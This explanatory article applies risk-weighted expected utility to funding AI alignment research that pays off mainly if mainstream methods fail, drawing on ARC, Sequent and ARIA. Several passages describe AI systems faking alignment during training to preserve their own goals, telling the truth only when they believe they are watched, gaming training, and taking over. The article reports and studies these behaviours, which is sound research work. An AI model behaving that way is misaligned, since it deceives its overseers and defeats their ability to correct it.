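# How risk-weighted decision rules value research that pays off only in the worst alignment worlds

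## What are risk-weighted rules, and which alignment research is in question?

A risk-weighted decision rule is a method for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. Expected utility theory, the standard approach, weights each possible result by its probability. In a risk-weighted rule, the weight also depends on how the result ranks among the others, so a cautious chooser can give bad results more weight than their probability.

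Such rules bear on which AI safety research to fund. Some of that research will probably achieve nothing, and its success would matter mainly if the usual ways of keeping AI systems in check had failed. A rule that puts extra weight on bad outcomes might favour these projects, even though people tend to call them risky.

The research in question is on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The definition in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also covers avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight. The problem gets harder as the systems become more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, explains why with chess: a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but not vice versa. As long as people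 can check what an AI system does, they can find its faults and train them away. Once they can no longer check, they can't tell a system that behaves well only under supervision from one that behaves well in general.

### Sorting worlds by how hard alignment is

Nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. Anthropic divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that already existed in 2023 are largely enough. Examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which relies on a written set of principles for much of that guidance. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic warned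 that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, gave a later version in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, a notoriously difficult problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he still considers a problem as hard as Apollo very possible because, in his view, researchers haven't yet reached the hard parts. People can still read through what a model did and judge it. The misbehaviour found so far was easy to recognise, often because the model wrote out its bad reasoning in plain words.

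He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. That kind of training rewards gathering money and influence. Enough of it could produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to act aligned during training so that its goals survive into deployment. Its good behaviour would then earn reward whatever its goals were, so further training would not correct them.

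Other researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replies in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode", since the models aren't really superhuman. The good record of recent models doesn't settle this dispute, because people can still check those models and the dispute is about systems they can't check.

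A hard world is a possible world where mainstream alignment methods fail on very capable AI systems. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer use those methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

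How hard a world is doesn't settle whether it ends in catastrophe. Christiano points out that developers might apply existing methods too carelessly even if those methods are sound in principle. The methods might also fail, and researchers might find another approach in time. Research can't help in every hard world, however. If Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is true, unconventional methods fail along with the conventional ones. Research for hard worlds can help where the usual methods fail but something else would work.

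### Programmes aimed at the hard worlds

Hard-world research is research that pays off mainly in hard worlds. Much of it is moonshots, which are projects with a low chance of success but a very large payoff if they succeed.

The clearest example is the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano returned to lead in 2026. ARC expects modern training techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. Its researchers work on paper first, rejecting any proposed algorithm if they can tell a plausible story of how it would eventually fail. They accept that they may miss methods that would have worked on realistic systems. In a 2025 survey of technical AI safety, the entry on this line of work, *Heuristic explanations*, lists its target as the worst case.

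ARC aims to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does. At present, to find out how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, researchers have to run the model and count. ARC wants to work out the rate from the model's internal calculations. If its researchers could do that for powerful models, they could predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. They might learn, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers could then use these predictions to train the model towards a better objective.

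Christiano describes two bets behind this plan. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so an automated search like the one that trains neural networks could also find explanations. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

Christiano supports making the bets anyway because of how other projects would fail. Most current work, he argues, tries to shape how models generalise from their training, to stop a misaligned model from doing damage, or to detect misalignment. Methods for the same job tend to fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, every method that relies on setting it up better would fail at once. Detection would then reveal the problem but not fix it. The world would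 probably have months or years to find a new approach, amid great confusion, and Christiano wants some of the thinking done beforehand. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single "backup plan".

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller ways the work could help, he estimates that it might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also notes that one of the main arguments against the project is that existing methods are probably good enough in principle, and that developers could lower the risk a good deal by pushing them closer to their limits.

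Other groups split their money among several long shots. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched Sequent, a non-profit, in June 2026. It describes its plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want to have principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to large tasks in the world. They don't expect the experimental programmes at AI companies to supply them.

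They hope to prove, among other things, that a training procedure brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level, given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Sequent will have to make simplifying assumptions about training. Its areas of interest include agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. The organisation hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Clark (2026) argues for this kind of work in *Import AI 461* on the grounds that monitoring today's systems and fixing their failures as they appear is roughly adequate, but won't be once AI systems build large parts of their successors. Sequent isn't a pure case of hard-world research, because its founders expect some of their ideas to improve ordinary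 methods too.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), started as a hard-world project but has largely stopped being one. The original rationale in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was that nobody could rely on current techniques to ensure safety. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

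In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that because of AI progress he now expected many of the capabilities his teams were meant to develop to appear soon anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled that phase. His successor, Nora Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now develops tools with which AI agents can write software and prove it correct. ARIA says the first demonstrations will be in cybersecurity. Secure software is useful whether alignment is easy or hard, so the programme's payoff no longer depends much on mainstream methods failing.

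### The mainstream contrast

Mainstream alignment research improves the methods that AI developers already use, and it is valuable if alignment is moderately difficult. It can produce concrete results quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again.

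The best methods reduced all ten faults, and that result is solid. The gains held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The experimenters also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

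Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks exist for them. They distinguish this work from problems such as extracting information that a model has but leaves out of its answers, where no benchmark can show whether a method worked. Hubinger would place alignment at the easy end of his scale if it required only removing detectable faults. In a hard world, a model might score well on a deception benchmark only because it has learned which answers score well.

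### What a risk-weighted rule changes

Suppose a fair coin toss decides how much good comes about in the world, with 100 units for heads and none for tails. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the toss has an expected utility of 50. A person who goes by expected utility is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 50 units. Someone who prefers the guaranteed 50, or would even take a guaranteed 40 over the toss, is risk-averse.

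Expected utility theory can easily explain this caution when the stakes are money. A second £50,000 usually improves a person's life less than the first, so a coin toss for £100,000 is worth less to them than a sure £50,000. But the units in the example already measure how good the result is, so the second 50 are worth exactly as much as the first, and the theory gives no reason for caution.

A risk-weighted rule gives the worse outcome a larger share of the weight without changing either outcome's probability or value. If tails gets three quarters of the weight and heads one quarter, the toss is worth 25 units. The chooser still believes that heads and tails are equally likely, but cares more about how things go if they go badly. The best-known rule of this kind is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability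 and on its rank from worst to best.

### A bad world or a wasted effort

A funder can be risk-averse in two ways, which Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *On the desire to make a difference*. Outcome risk aversion is aversion to risk in how good the world turns out to be, whoever causes it. Difference-making risk aversion is aversion to risk in how much good one's own action adds compared with doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues observe that many donors prefer fighting poverty to reducing existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its future), and often cite risk aversion as the reason. They argue that this reason makes sense only if the donors fear making no difference themselves.

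The two attitudes can disagree about the same purchase. Suppose the coin toss will happen whatever the funder does, and the funder can give up 10 units of good for a ticket that returns 20 if the coin lands tails. In the last column of the table, the worse result again gets three quarters of the weight.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world without the ticket | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
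| The world with the ticket | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| The difference the ticket makes | −10 | +10 | 0 | −5 |

The ticket leaves expected utility unchanged. A funder who applies the risk weights to the state of the world should buy it, because it raises the worst result from 0 to 10 and the risk-weighted value from 25 to 30. A funder who applies the same weights to the ticket's gains and losses alone should refuse it, because its worst result is a loss of 10. Fire insurance works the same way. A policy taken alone is a bet that the buyer will probably lose, but it is sensible to buy because it pays out when the house has burned down.

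Hard-world research resembles the ticket if hard worlds are the ones where things go badly. A funder pays for the research in every world, but it helps mainly in those where mainstream methods have failed. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down and a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals. If these are independent, the chance of both is about 2–3%. Mogensen, in *Long-termism for risk averse altruists*, a talk on whether altruists should try to influence the far future, asks whether risk aversion should make people more or less willing to back efforts with so small a chance of preventing a catastrophe. A funder who dreads a bad world would see ARC's work as insurance, while one who dreads having wasted the money would see it as a gamble.

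## How does a risk-weighted rule put a value on a piece of research?

To value an alignment project as insurance, a funder needs a rule that turns a range of possible futures into one number. The funder calculates that number with and without the project, and the difference is the project's value. Buchak's rule, REU, uses the same outcomes and probabilities as expected utility but combines them differently.

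### Building the formula

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) introduces the rule with an example about a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it's warm (probability 0.4) and 6 if it's hot (probability 0.4). Its expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

We also get 4 if we order the outcomes from worst to best and multiply each increase in value by the probability of reaching it. The trip is certain to yield at least 2. With probability 0.8 (warm or hot) it yields at least 1 more, and with probability 0.4 (hot) it yields a further 3. That gives 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. This only rearranges the calculation, but it now uses the probabilities of doing *at least this well*, which Buchak lets people reweight.

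They do it with a risk function, r, which turns each of those chances into a decision weight. Someone who cares most about how things go if they go badly will discount an improvement that arrives only in the luckier cases. If r(p) = p², the 0.8 shrinks to 0.64 and the 0.4 shrinks to 0.16:

| Step up in utility | Size | Chance of getting at least that much | Weight, r(p) = p² | Size × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
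| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Total | | | | 3.12 |

So the trip has an REU of 3.12. In general, take outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and must never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. The chooser is risk-averse if r is convex (gets steeper as p rises) and risk-seeking if r is concave (gets flatter).

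Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, writes the same rule as a set of weights on the outcomes. An outcome's weight is r of the chance of doing at least that well minus r of the chance of doing better. At the beach, the cold day gets 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, the warm day gets 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and the hot day gets 0.16. These weights sum to one, as probabilities do, but the hot day's weight is lower than its probability and the other two days' weights are higher than theirs.

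If this person hated heat, the hot day would be the worst outcome. Its probability would still be 0.4, but its weight would be 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, four times as large as before.

*Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) shows why the simpler method of applying r directly to each outcome's own probability doesn't work. Suppose r squares each probability, and a guaranteed 10 units is improved to a coin toss between 10 and 11. The guarantee is worth 10, but the coin toss is worth only 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 = 5.25, so a change that could only help has nearly halved the value. The simpler method violates stochastic dominance because it can rank an option lower even though that option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level.

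Buchak's formula gives the toss 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 10.25. As long as r is strictly increasing, an REU funder, however cautious, will accept any free reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Wakker credits the economist John Quiggin with finding this way of transforming probabilities, in 1982.

### How cautious is r(p) = p²?

*Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures*, a 2023 paper on measuring financial risk, treats a family of rules that value a gamble at the average of the worst result in several independent draws. With r(p) = p², there are two draws. If the beach weather were drawn twice and the visitor got the worse result, the average utility would be 3.12.

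Pettigrew calibrates risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ by asking what guaranteed amount a person would accept in place of a gamble. Suppose the gamble pays either 100 units or nothing. Someone with an exponent of about 1.5, whom Pettigrew calls moderately risk-averse, would swap a 50% chance of winning for a guaranteed 35 units, an 80% chance for 72, and a 10% chance for 4. With an exponent of 2, the break-even amounts are 25, 64 and 1. Squaring is therefore fairly cautious, more so than Pettigrew's moderate case, and it proportionally reduces the value of small chances of a large gain the most.

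This caution comes from r rather than from the utilities, which already measure how good the world is. According to *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025), the function that transforms probabilities in models of this type captures attitude to risk, while the utility function describes attitude to wealth. In her 2019 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, Buchak described r as a trade-off between two virtues, prudence (making sure that things don't go too badly whatever happens) and venturesomeness (keeping some chance that they go very well).

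### Why the rest of the world matters

A funder who goes by expected utility can value a project without considering how the rest of the world might turn out. If the project adds 100 units with probability 0.01, it's worth 1 unit. Buchak points out that this shortcut fails for other rules. Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the same 100 units count for more in a future that would otherwise be among the worst than in one that would otherwise be among the best. The funder therefore has to describe how the whole world might turn out before valuing any project.

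Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes an attempt to do this for real causes. Its model has eight states of the world, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether egg-laying hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Under REU, the value of a hen-welfare campaign in such a model can depend on the probability of an existential catastrophe, because that probability affects how far down the ranking the hens' suffering falls.

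The one exception is something that adds the same amount to every outcome. It raises u₁ by that amount and leaves the later steps unchanged, so REU rises by exactly that amount whatever r is. Likewise, if paying for a project makes every possible future worse by half a unit, the funder should subtract half a unit.

### Three programmes with the same expected value

Buchak uses the rule to compare three ways of doing good. A steady increase programme is almost certain to make the world slightly better, such as the charities she cites that hand out malaria nets or give cash to poor people. Existential insurance lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, which is the aim of campaigns against nuclear weapons and for pandemic precautions. An existential lottery ticket raises the small probability of a very good outcome, such as the colonisation of Mars. An alignment project that lowers the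 chance of an AI catastrophe is existential insurance, provided the catastrophe is much worse than most other possible outcomes.

She puts the bad outcome at −100, the neutral one at 0 and the good one at 100. She leaves the probabilities open, so this example uses 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The insurance moves 0.01 of probability from the bad outcome to the neutral one, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from the neutral outcome to the good one. The steady increase adds 1.25 units in the neutral case only, which is worth 1 unit on average because that case has probability 0.8. All three programmes therefore raise expected utility by 1.

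With r(p) = p², the REU of the status quo is −100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −18. The 0.9 is the chance of avoiding the bad outcome, and the 0.1 is the chance of reaching the good one. The programmes change the sum as follows:

- **Steady increase:** −100 + 0.9² × 101.25 + 0.1² × 98.75 = −17.00
- **Existential insurance:** −100 + 0.91² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −16.19
- **Existential lottery ticket:** −100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.11² × 100 = −17.79

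| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| Steady increase | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The order follows from the shape of r. The insurance raises the chance of avoiding the bad outcome from 0.90 to 0.91, so its gain depends on the average slope of r between those points, which is 1.81. The lottery ticket's gain depends on the average slope from 0.10 to 0.11, which is 0.21. The steady increase improves every case ranked between 0.1 and 0.9 from the top, and the average slope over that range is 1. A convex function gets steeper from left to right, so the slope at the right-hand end exceeds the average over the middle, which exceeds the slope at the left-hand end. Any strictly convex r would give the same order, for any probabilities that leave room for the shifts, though the sizes of the gaps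 would change.

Buchak also proves the ranking using mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of a gamble outwards in both directions while keeping the average the same. Starting from the world with the insurance, moving 0.01 of probability from the neutral outcome to the bad one and raising the remaining neutral cases by 1.25 gives the world with the steady increase. Another spread gives the world with the lottery ticket. Anyone who dislikes spreads in how good the world turns out to be will therefore rank the insurance first, the steady increase second and the lottery ticket last, whether or not they use REU. This makes the ranking much more robust than the values 1.81 and 0.21, which depend on the square.

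### Why the sure thing never comes first

A strictly risk-seeking funder, whose r is concave, ranks the three in the opposite order: lottery ticket, steady increase, insurance. The steady increase comes second either way. Buchak calls this surprising, and it is, since people often give caution as their reason for preferring a charity that is sure to help somebody. She concludes that risk attitudes alone never favour the steady increase over both of the others. Within her framework, that preference requires ambiguity aversion, a separate dislike of unknown probabilities.

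The conclusion holds for funders who are either risk-averse or risk-seeking throughout. It can fail for a funder whose r is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, because such a funder barely responds to a one-point change in the chance of either extreme. With r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, for example, the steady increase gains 1.18 units, the lottery ticket 0.56 and the insurance 0.52. This would be an odd attitude to base a funding policy on, and it seems to be the reverse of the usual one. Buchak notes that the common S-shaped pattern makes people risk-seeking about small probabilities of a large gain.

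She mentions another exception in a footnote. If the sure programme adds exactly 1 unit in every outcome, including the catastrophe, its REU gain is 1 whatever r is, and a funder with extreme risk aversion could prefer it to the insurance. The insurance makes the catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the worst case remains at −100, while the sure programme raises it to −99. In the limit, a funder who looks only at the worst case (the maximin rule) will always choose the sure programme here.

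With these probabilities and r(p) = pᵏ, the funder prefers the insurance until k exceeds about 37. At that point, the funder would value a 90% chance of 100 units about as much as a guaranteed 2 units. Few people who call themselves risk-averse mean anything that extreme.

Real programmes won't have equal expected values, so the ranking shows only which kinds of programme risk aversion favours. The example's numbers give a sense of how strongly it favours them. To match the steady increase, the insurance would need to lower the chance of the bad outcome by only 0.55 percentage points, instead of the 1 point that expected utility requires. The lottery ticket would need to raise the chance of the good outcome by 4.1 points. So a cautious funder could rationally buy insurance that is a little over half as effective, in expected terms, as the steady programme. Whether that margin is enough in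 a real case depends on the probabilities and on ethics. Buchak points out that the claim that these catastrophes are far worse than a world that still contains poverty and early death relies on a particular way of adding up what is good.

### The gain from any small change in probability

The three programmes are special cases of a more general result. Let G(u) be the probability, before anyone funds the project, that the world turns out at least as good as u. Wakker draws the value of a gamble as the area under a curve that plots the transformed probability against u. For REU, the curve's height at each u is r(G(u)).

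Suppose a project moves a small probability e from an outcome worth a to a better one worth b. The chance of reaching any level between a and b goes up by e. The chance of reaching any other level stays the same, because the project hasn't moved anything across it. At each level in between, the height of the curve rises from r(G(u)) to r(G(u) + e). For small e, that rise is about e times r′(G(u)), where r′ is the slope of r. Adding up the rises from a to b gives the gain in REU:

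gain ≈ e × ∫ₐᵇ r′(G(u)) du

Under expected utility, r′ is 1 everywhere and the gain is e × (b − a), the probability moved times the improvement. Under REU, each unit of improvement is weighted by an amount that depends on how likely the world already was to reach that level. With r(p) = p², the weight is 2G(u), which is close to 2 at levels the world will almost certainly reach, 1 (as in expected utility) at levels it has an even chance of reaching, and close to 0 at levels it will almost certainly miss.

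The formula comes within 0.01 of both earlier results. Between −100 and 0, G(u) is 0.9 and the weight is 1.8, so the insurance gains about 0.01 × 100 × 1.8 = 1.80. Between 0 and 100, the weight is 0.2, so the lottery ticket gains about 0.20. Both figures are too low because the shift itself changes the probabilities slightly.

This is a standard result about rules that weight outcomes by rank. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) derives it in one line for the risk measures used in finance. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, gives an economist's version, building on work by Chew, Karni and Safra. For small changes in probability, a person who follows such a rule acts like an expected utility maximiser with a "local" utility function, whose slope at each level depends on that level's rank. A funder making small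 grants could therefore compute the weights once and then use ordinary expected values, but would have to recompute the weights after any large change in the odds, because the utility function is only local.

Other risk-averse rules fit the same formula with different weights. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* includes a well-known one, conditional value-at-risk, in this family. It values a gamble at the average of its worst cases, say the worst tenth. The weight is then 10 within the worst tenth and 0 above it. In Buchak's example the worst tenth is the catastrophe, so the insurance would gain 10 units and the other two programmes nothing.

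A project can also move probability across several stretches of the ranking. Suppose success turned the catastrophe straight into the best future, from −100 to 100, again with probability 0.01. Under expected utility, the gain is 2. Under REU with the square, it is about 0.01 × (100 × 1.8 + 100 × 0.2), which is also 2, because the extra weight on escaping the catastrophe offsets the reduced weight on reaching the best future. The exact cancellation results from the symmetrical probabilities, but in general a risk-averse funder gives more weight than expected utility does to escaping the worst outcomes and less to gains near the top.

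### Where the odds of success come in

The project's chance of success affects the gain only through e, the total amount of probability it shifts. The grant in Buchak's example could be spent in two ways. One is a programme of modest improvements that is sure to lower the chance of the catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.09. The other is a moonshot with a 10% chance of removing the danger entirely and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The moonshot also brings the chance of the catastrophe to 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09.

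Both projects leave the world with the same outcomes at the same probabilities, so they have the same REU for any r. Each gains 1.81 units under the square. A funder who is averse to risk in how the world turns out has no reason to prefer the reliable programme, even though the moonshot will probably achieve nothing.

However, a project's value depends heavily on which outcome it improves. A third project has a 1.25% chance of turning the neutral future into the best one. The neutral future has probability 0.8, so the project moves 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01 of probability up by 100 units, just as the insurance does. But it raises the risk-weighted value by only 0.21, about a ninth as much, because its benefit comes higher in the ranking of outcomes.

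The same calculation applies to the Alignment Research Center, whose research Christiano thinks might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. To illustrate the method, this example crudely values a takeover at 0 and every other future at 100. The expected gain is then 0.40 units, while under r(p) = p² the gain is 100 × (0.804² − 0.8²), or about 0.64. Christiano gives the organisation only a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, but his estimate of the risk reduction already accounts for that, so the gain shouldn't be discounted again.

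## Does extra weight on bad outcomes favour research for the hardest worlds over mainstream research?

The estimate for the Alignment Research Center put a value on cutting takeover risk from 20% to 19.6% without specifying which worlds the improvement came from. Specifying them would not have changed the value. This is a problem for the argument that risk aversion raises the value of research aimed at hard worlds more than that of mainstream research. The argument is that risk-averse rules give extra weight to bad outcomes and hard worlds are bad, so a risk-averse funder should give extra weight to hard worlds.

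Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) ranks outcomes, whereas a hard world is a fact about which alignment methods work. A hard world can lead to several outcomes, so a funder can't rank it without knowing which one occurs.

### Difficulty and badness

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) gives the most detailed scale of alignment difficulty. Its levels differ in which techniques would be enough to align an AI system that transforms the world. At level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. At level 6, researchers also need tools that detect deceptive thinking inside the model. At level 8, they need a theory worked out in advance, because experiments are either useless or too dangerous. At level 10, nothing works. Martin defines difficulty as the complexity and effort that alignment requires, and warns in a footnote that the scale doesn't measure how hard it is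 to avoid an existential catastrophe overall.

Worlds where alignment is easy can still end badly. Martin points out that people can misuse an aligned system however hard it was to align, so misuse is a relatively bigger problem where alignment is easy. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, adds that even at levels 1 to 3, developers who give powerful systems crude objectives will cause a catastrophe if nobody intervenes. Commercial pressure might also lead companies to deliberately hand decisions to systems that pursue bad proxies for human values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking until people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This can happen even if no system abruptly seizes power and mainstream alignment methods work.

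Hard worlds can also end well, for instance if strong evidence that alignment is very hard persuades governments and developers to stop. Catastrophe is presumably more likely in hard worlds than in easy ones, but REU depends only on its total probability across all worlds and on how bad it is.

### With only two outcomes, the programmes tie

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, catastrophe (worth 0) and survival (worth 100), and three possible levels of alignment difficulty. All the numbers here are illustrative.

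| World | Probability | Chance of survival in that world | Contribution to overall survival | Contribution to overall catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.705 | 0.295 |

A mainstream programme raises the chance of survival in the middle world from 0.70 to about 0.733. That world has probability 0.3, so the programme adds 0.01 to the overall survival probability P. A hard-world programme raises the chance of survival in the hard world from 0.10 to 0.15, which also adds 0.01 to P. Either programme therefore raises P from 0.705 to 0.715. With r(p) = p², this raises the REU by 1.42, from 100 × 0.705² = 49.70 to 100 × 0.715² = 51.12.

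The funder gives catastrophe a weight of 1 − 0.705², or about 0.50, although its probability is 0.295. This extra weight applies to catastrophes in all three worlds alike. The hard world contains most of the catastrophes, but that is a reason to work on it only if the concentration makes catastrophes cheaper to prevent there.

The tie holds for every rule that looks only at the probabilities of final outcomes, including expected utility, conditional value-at-risk and maximin. In fact, risk aversion can't change the order of *any* two programmes in this model. If r is strictly increasing, the programme that leaves P higher always has the higher REU. A mainstream programme that adds 1.1 percentage points beats a hard-world programme that adds 1.0, however cautious the funder is. (How either programme compares with, say, malaria nets does depend on risk aversion and on P.)

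Side effects don't break the tie either. Martin argues that inadequate alignment techniques can do harm by making AI systems more capable while hiding their misalignment. Suppose the mainstream programme adds 1.2 points of survival in the middle world but loses 0.2 points in the hard one. Its net effect is still 1.0 points, so the tie remains.

So the funder has to compare how many percentage points each programme adds to the chance of survival, which doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. In *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris gives an expected-value reason for working on surprisingly bad worlds. Suppose the chance of success rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment progress overtakes the difficulty of the problem. The curve is steepest where success and failure are equally likely, so extra progress helps most there. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should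 therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it's very likely should work on better ones.

This reasoning favours the middle world over the hardest one. The slope of a logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival in that world. Multiplying by each world's probability gives 0.063 for the middle world, 0.024 for the easy one and 0.018 for the hard one. The same amount of progress therefore adds 3.5 times as much expected survival in the middle world as in the hard one. A commenter on the essay replies that if everyone is already working on the 50% worlds, the neglected 90% worlds may still be the better choice. That could be right, but again, both an expected utility funder and a risk-averse funder would have to take neglectedness into account.

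### Bostrom's maxim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb maxipok. In the two-outcome model, every funder with a strictly increasing r follows it.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes the assumption that would justify it, called Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the value of the future must fall almost entirely into two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and nobody's actions can move it anywhere else. Forethought rejects this. For example, a dictator with permanent control of the world could produce a society anywhere between the best and the worst possible, depending on what they wanted.

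Without Dichotomy, a project can do good in two ways. Forethought separates them with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it, with the subscript b for the baseline and x for the world with the project. If catastrophe is worth 0, the gain in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Forethought calls the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. If all surviving futures have the same value K, the REU version simply replaces each P with r(P):

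(r(Pₓ) − r(P_b)) × K_b + r(Pₓ) × (Kₓ − K_b).

A convex r makes r(P) smaller than P, which shrinks the trajectory term. When survival is already likely, it also enlarges the existential term. Risk aversion therefore pushes a funder towards maxipok, but the funder must be very risk-averse to agree with it fully. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% less valuable. A funder following maxipok would accept the government. If survival without the government is worth 100, an expected utility funder values the prospect at 99 without it and 95 with it, and so rejects it. A funder with r(p) = p² also rejects it, because the values are then about 98 and 95. With r(p) = pᵏ, the funder accepts it only if k exceeds about 5.1.

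The tie between alignment programmes thus depends on there being only two values. A third value can break the tie, and which programme benefits depends on where that value falls.

### When failure in hard worlds is worse

Suppose a catastrophe in a hard world is worth −100, a catastrophe in an easier world is worth 0, and survival is worth 100. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The hard-world programme moves 0.005 of probability from −100 to 100. The mainstream programme moves 0.01 from 0 to 100. Both raise expected utility by 1. The REU of the status quo is −100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.7² × 100 = 30, and the programmes change it as follows:

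- **Hard-world programme:** −100 + 0.905² × 100 + 0.705² × 100 = 31.605
- **Mainstream programme:** −100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.71² × 100 = 31.41

Hard-world research now gains 1.605 and mainstream research gains 1.41. Half of the hard-world programme's benefit comes from improving on the very worst outcome, where each unit counts for about 1.8. The other half comes from raising outcomes from 0 to 100, where each unit counts for about 1.4. All of the mainstream programme's benefit comes from this second kind of improvement.

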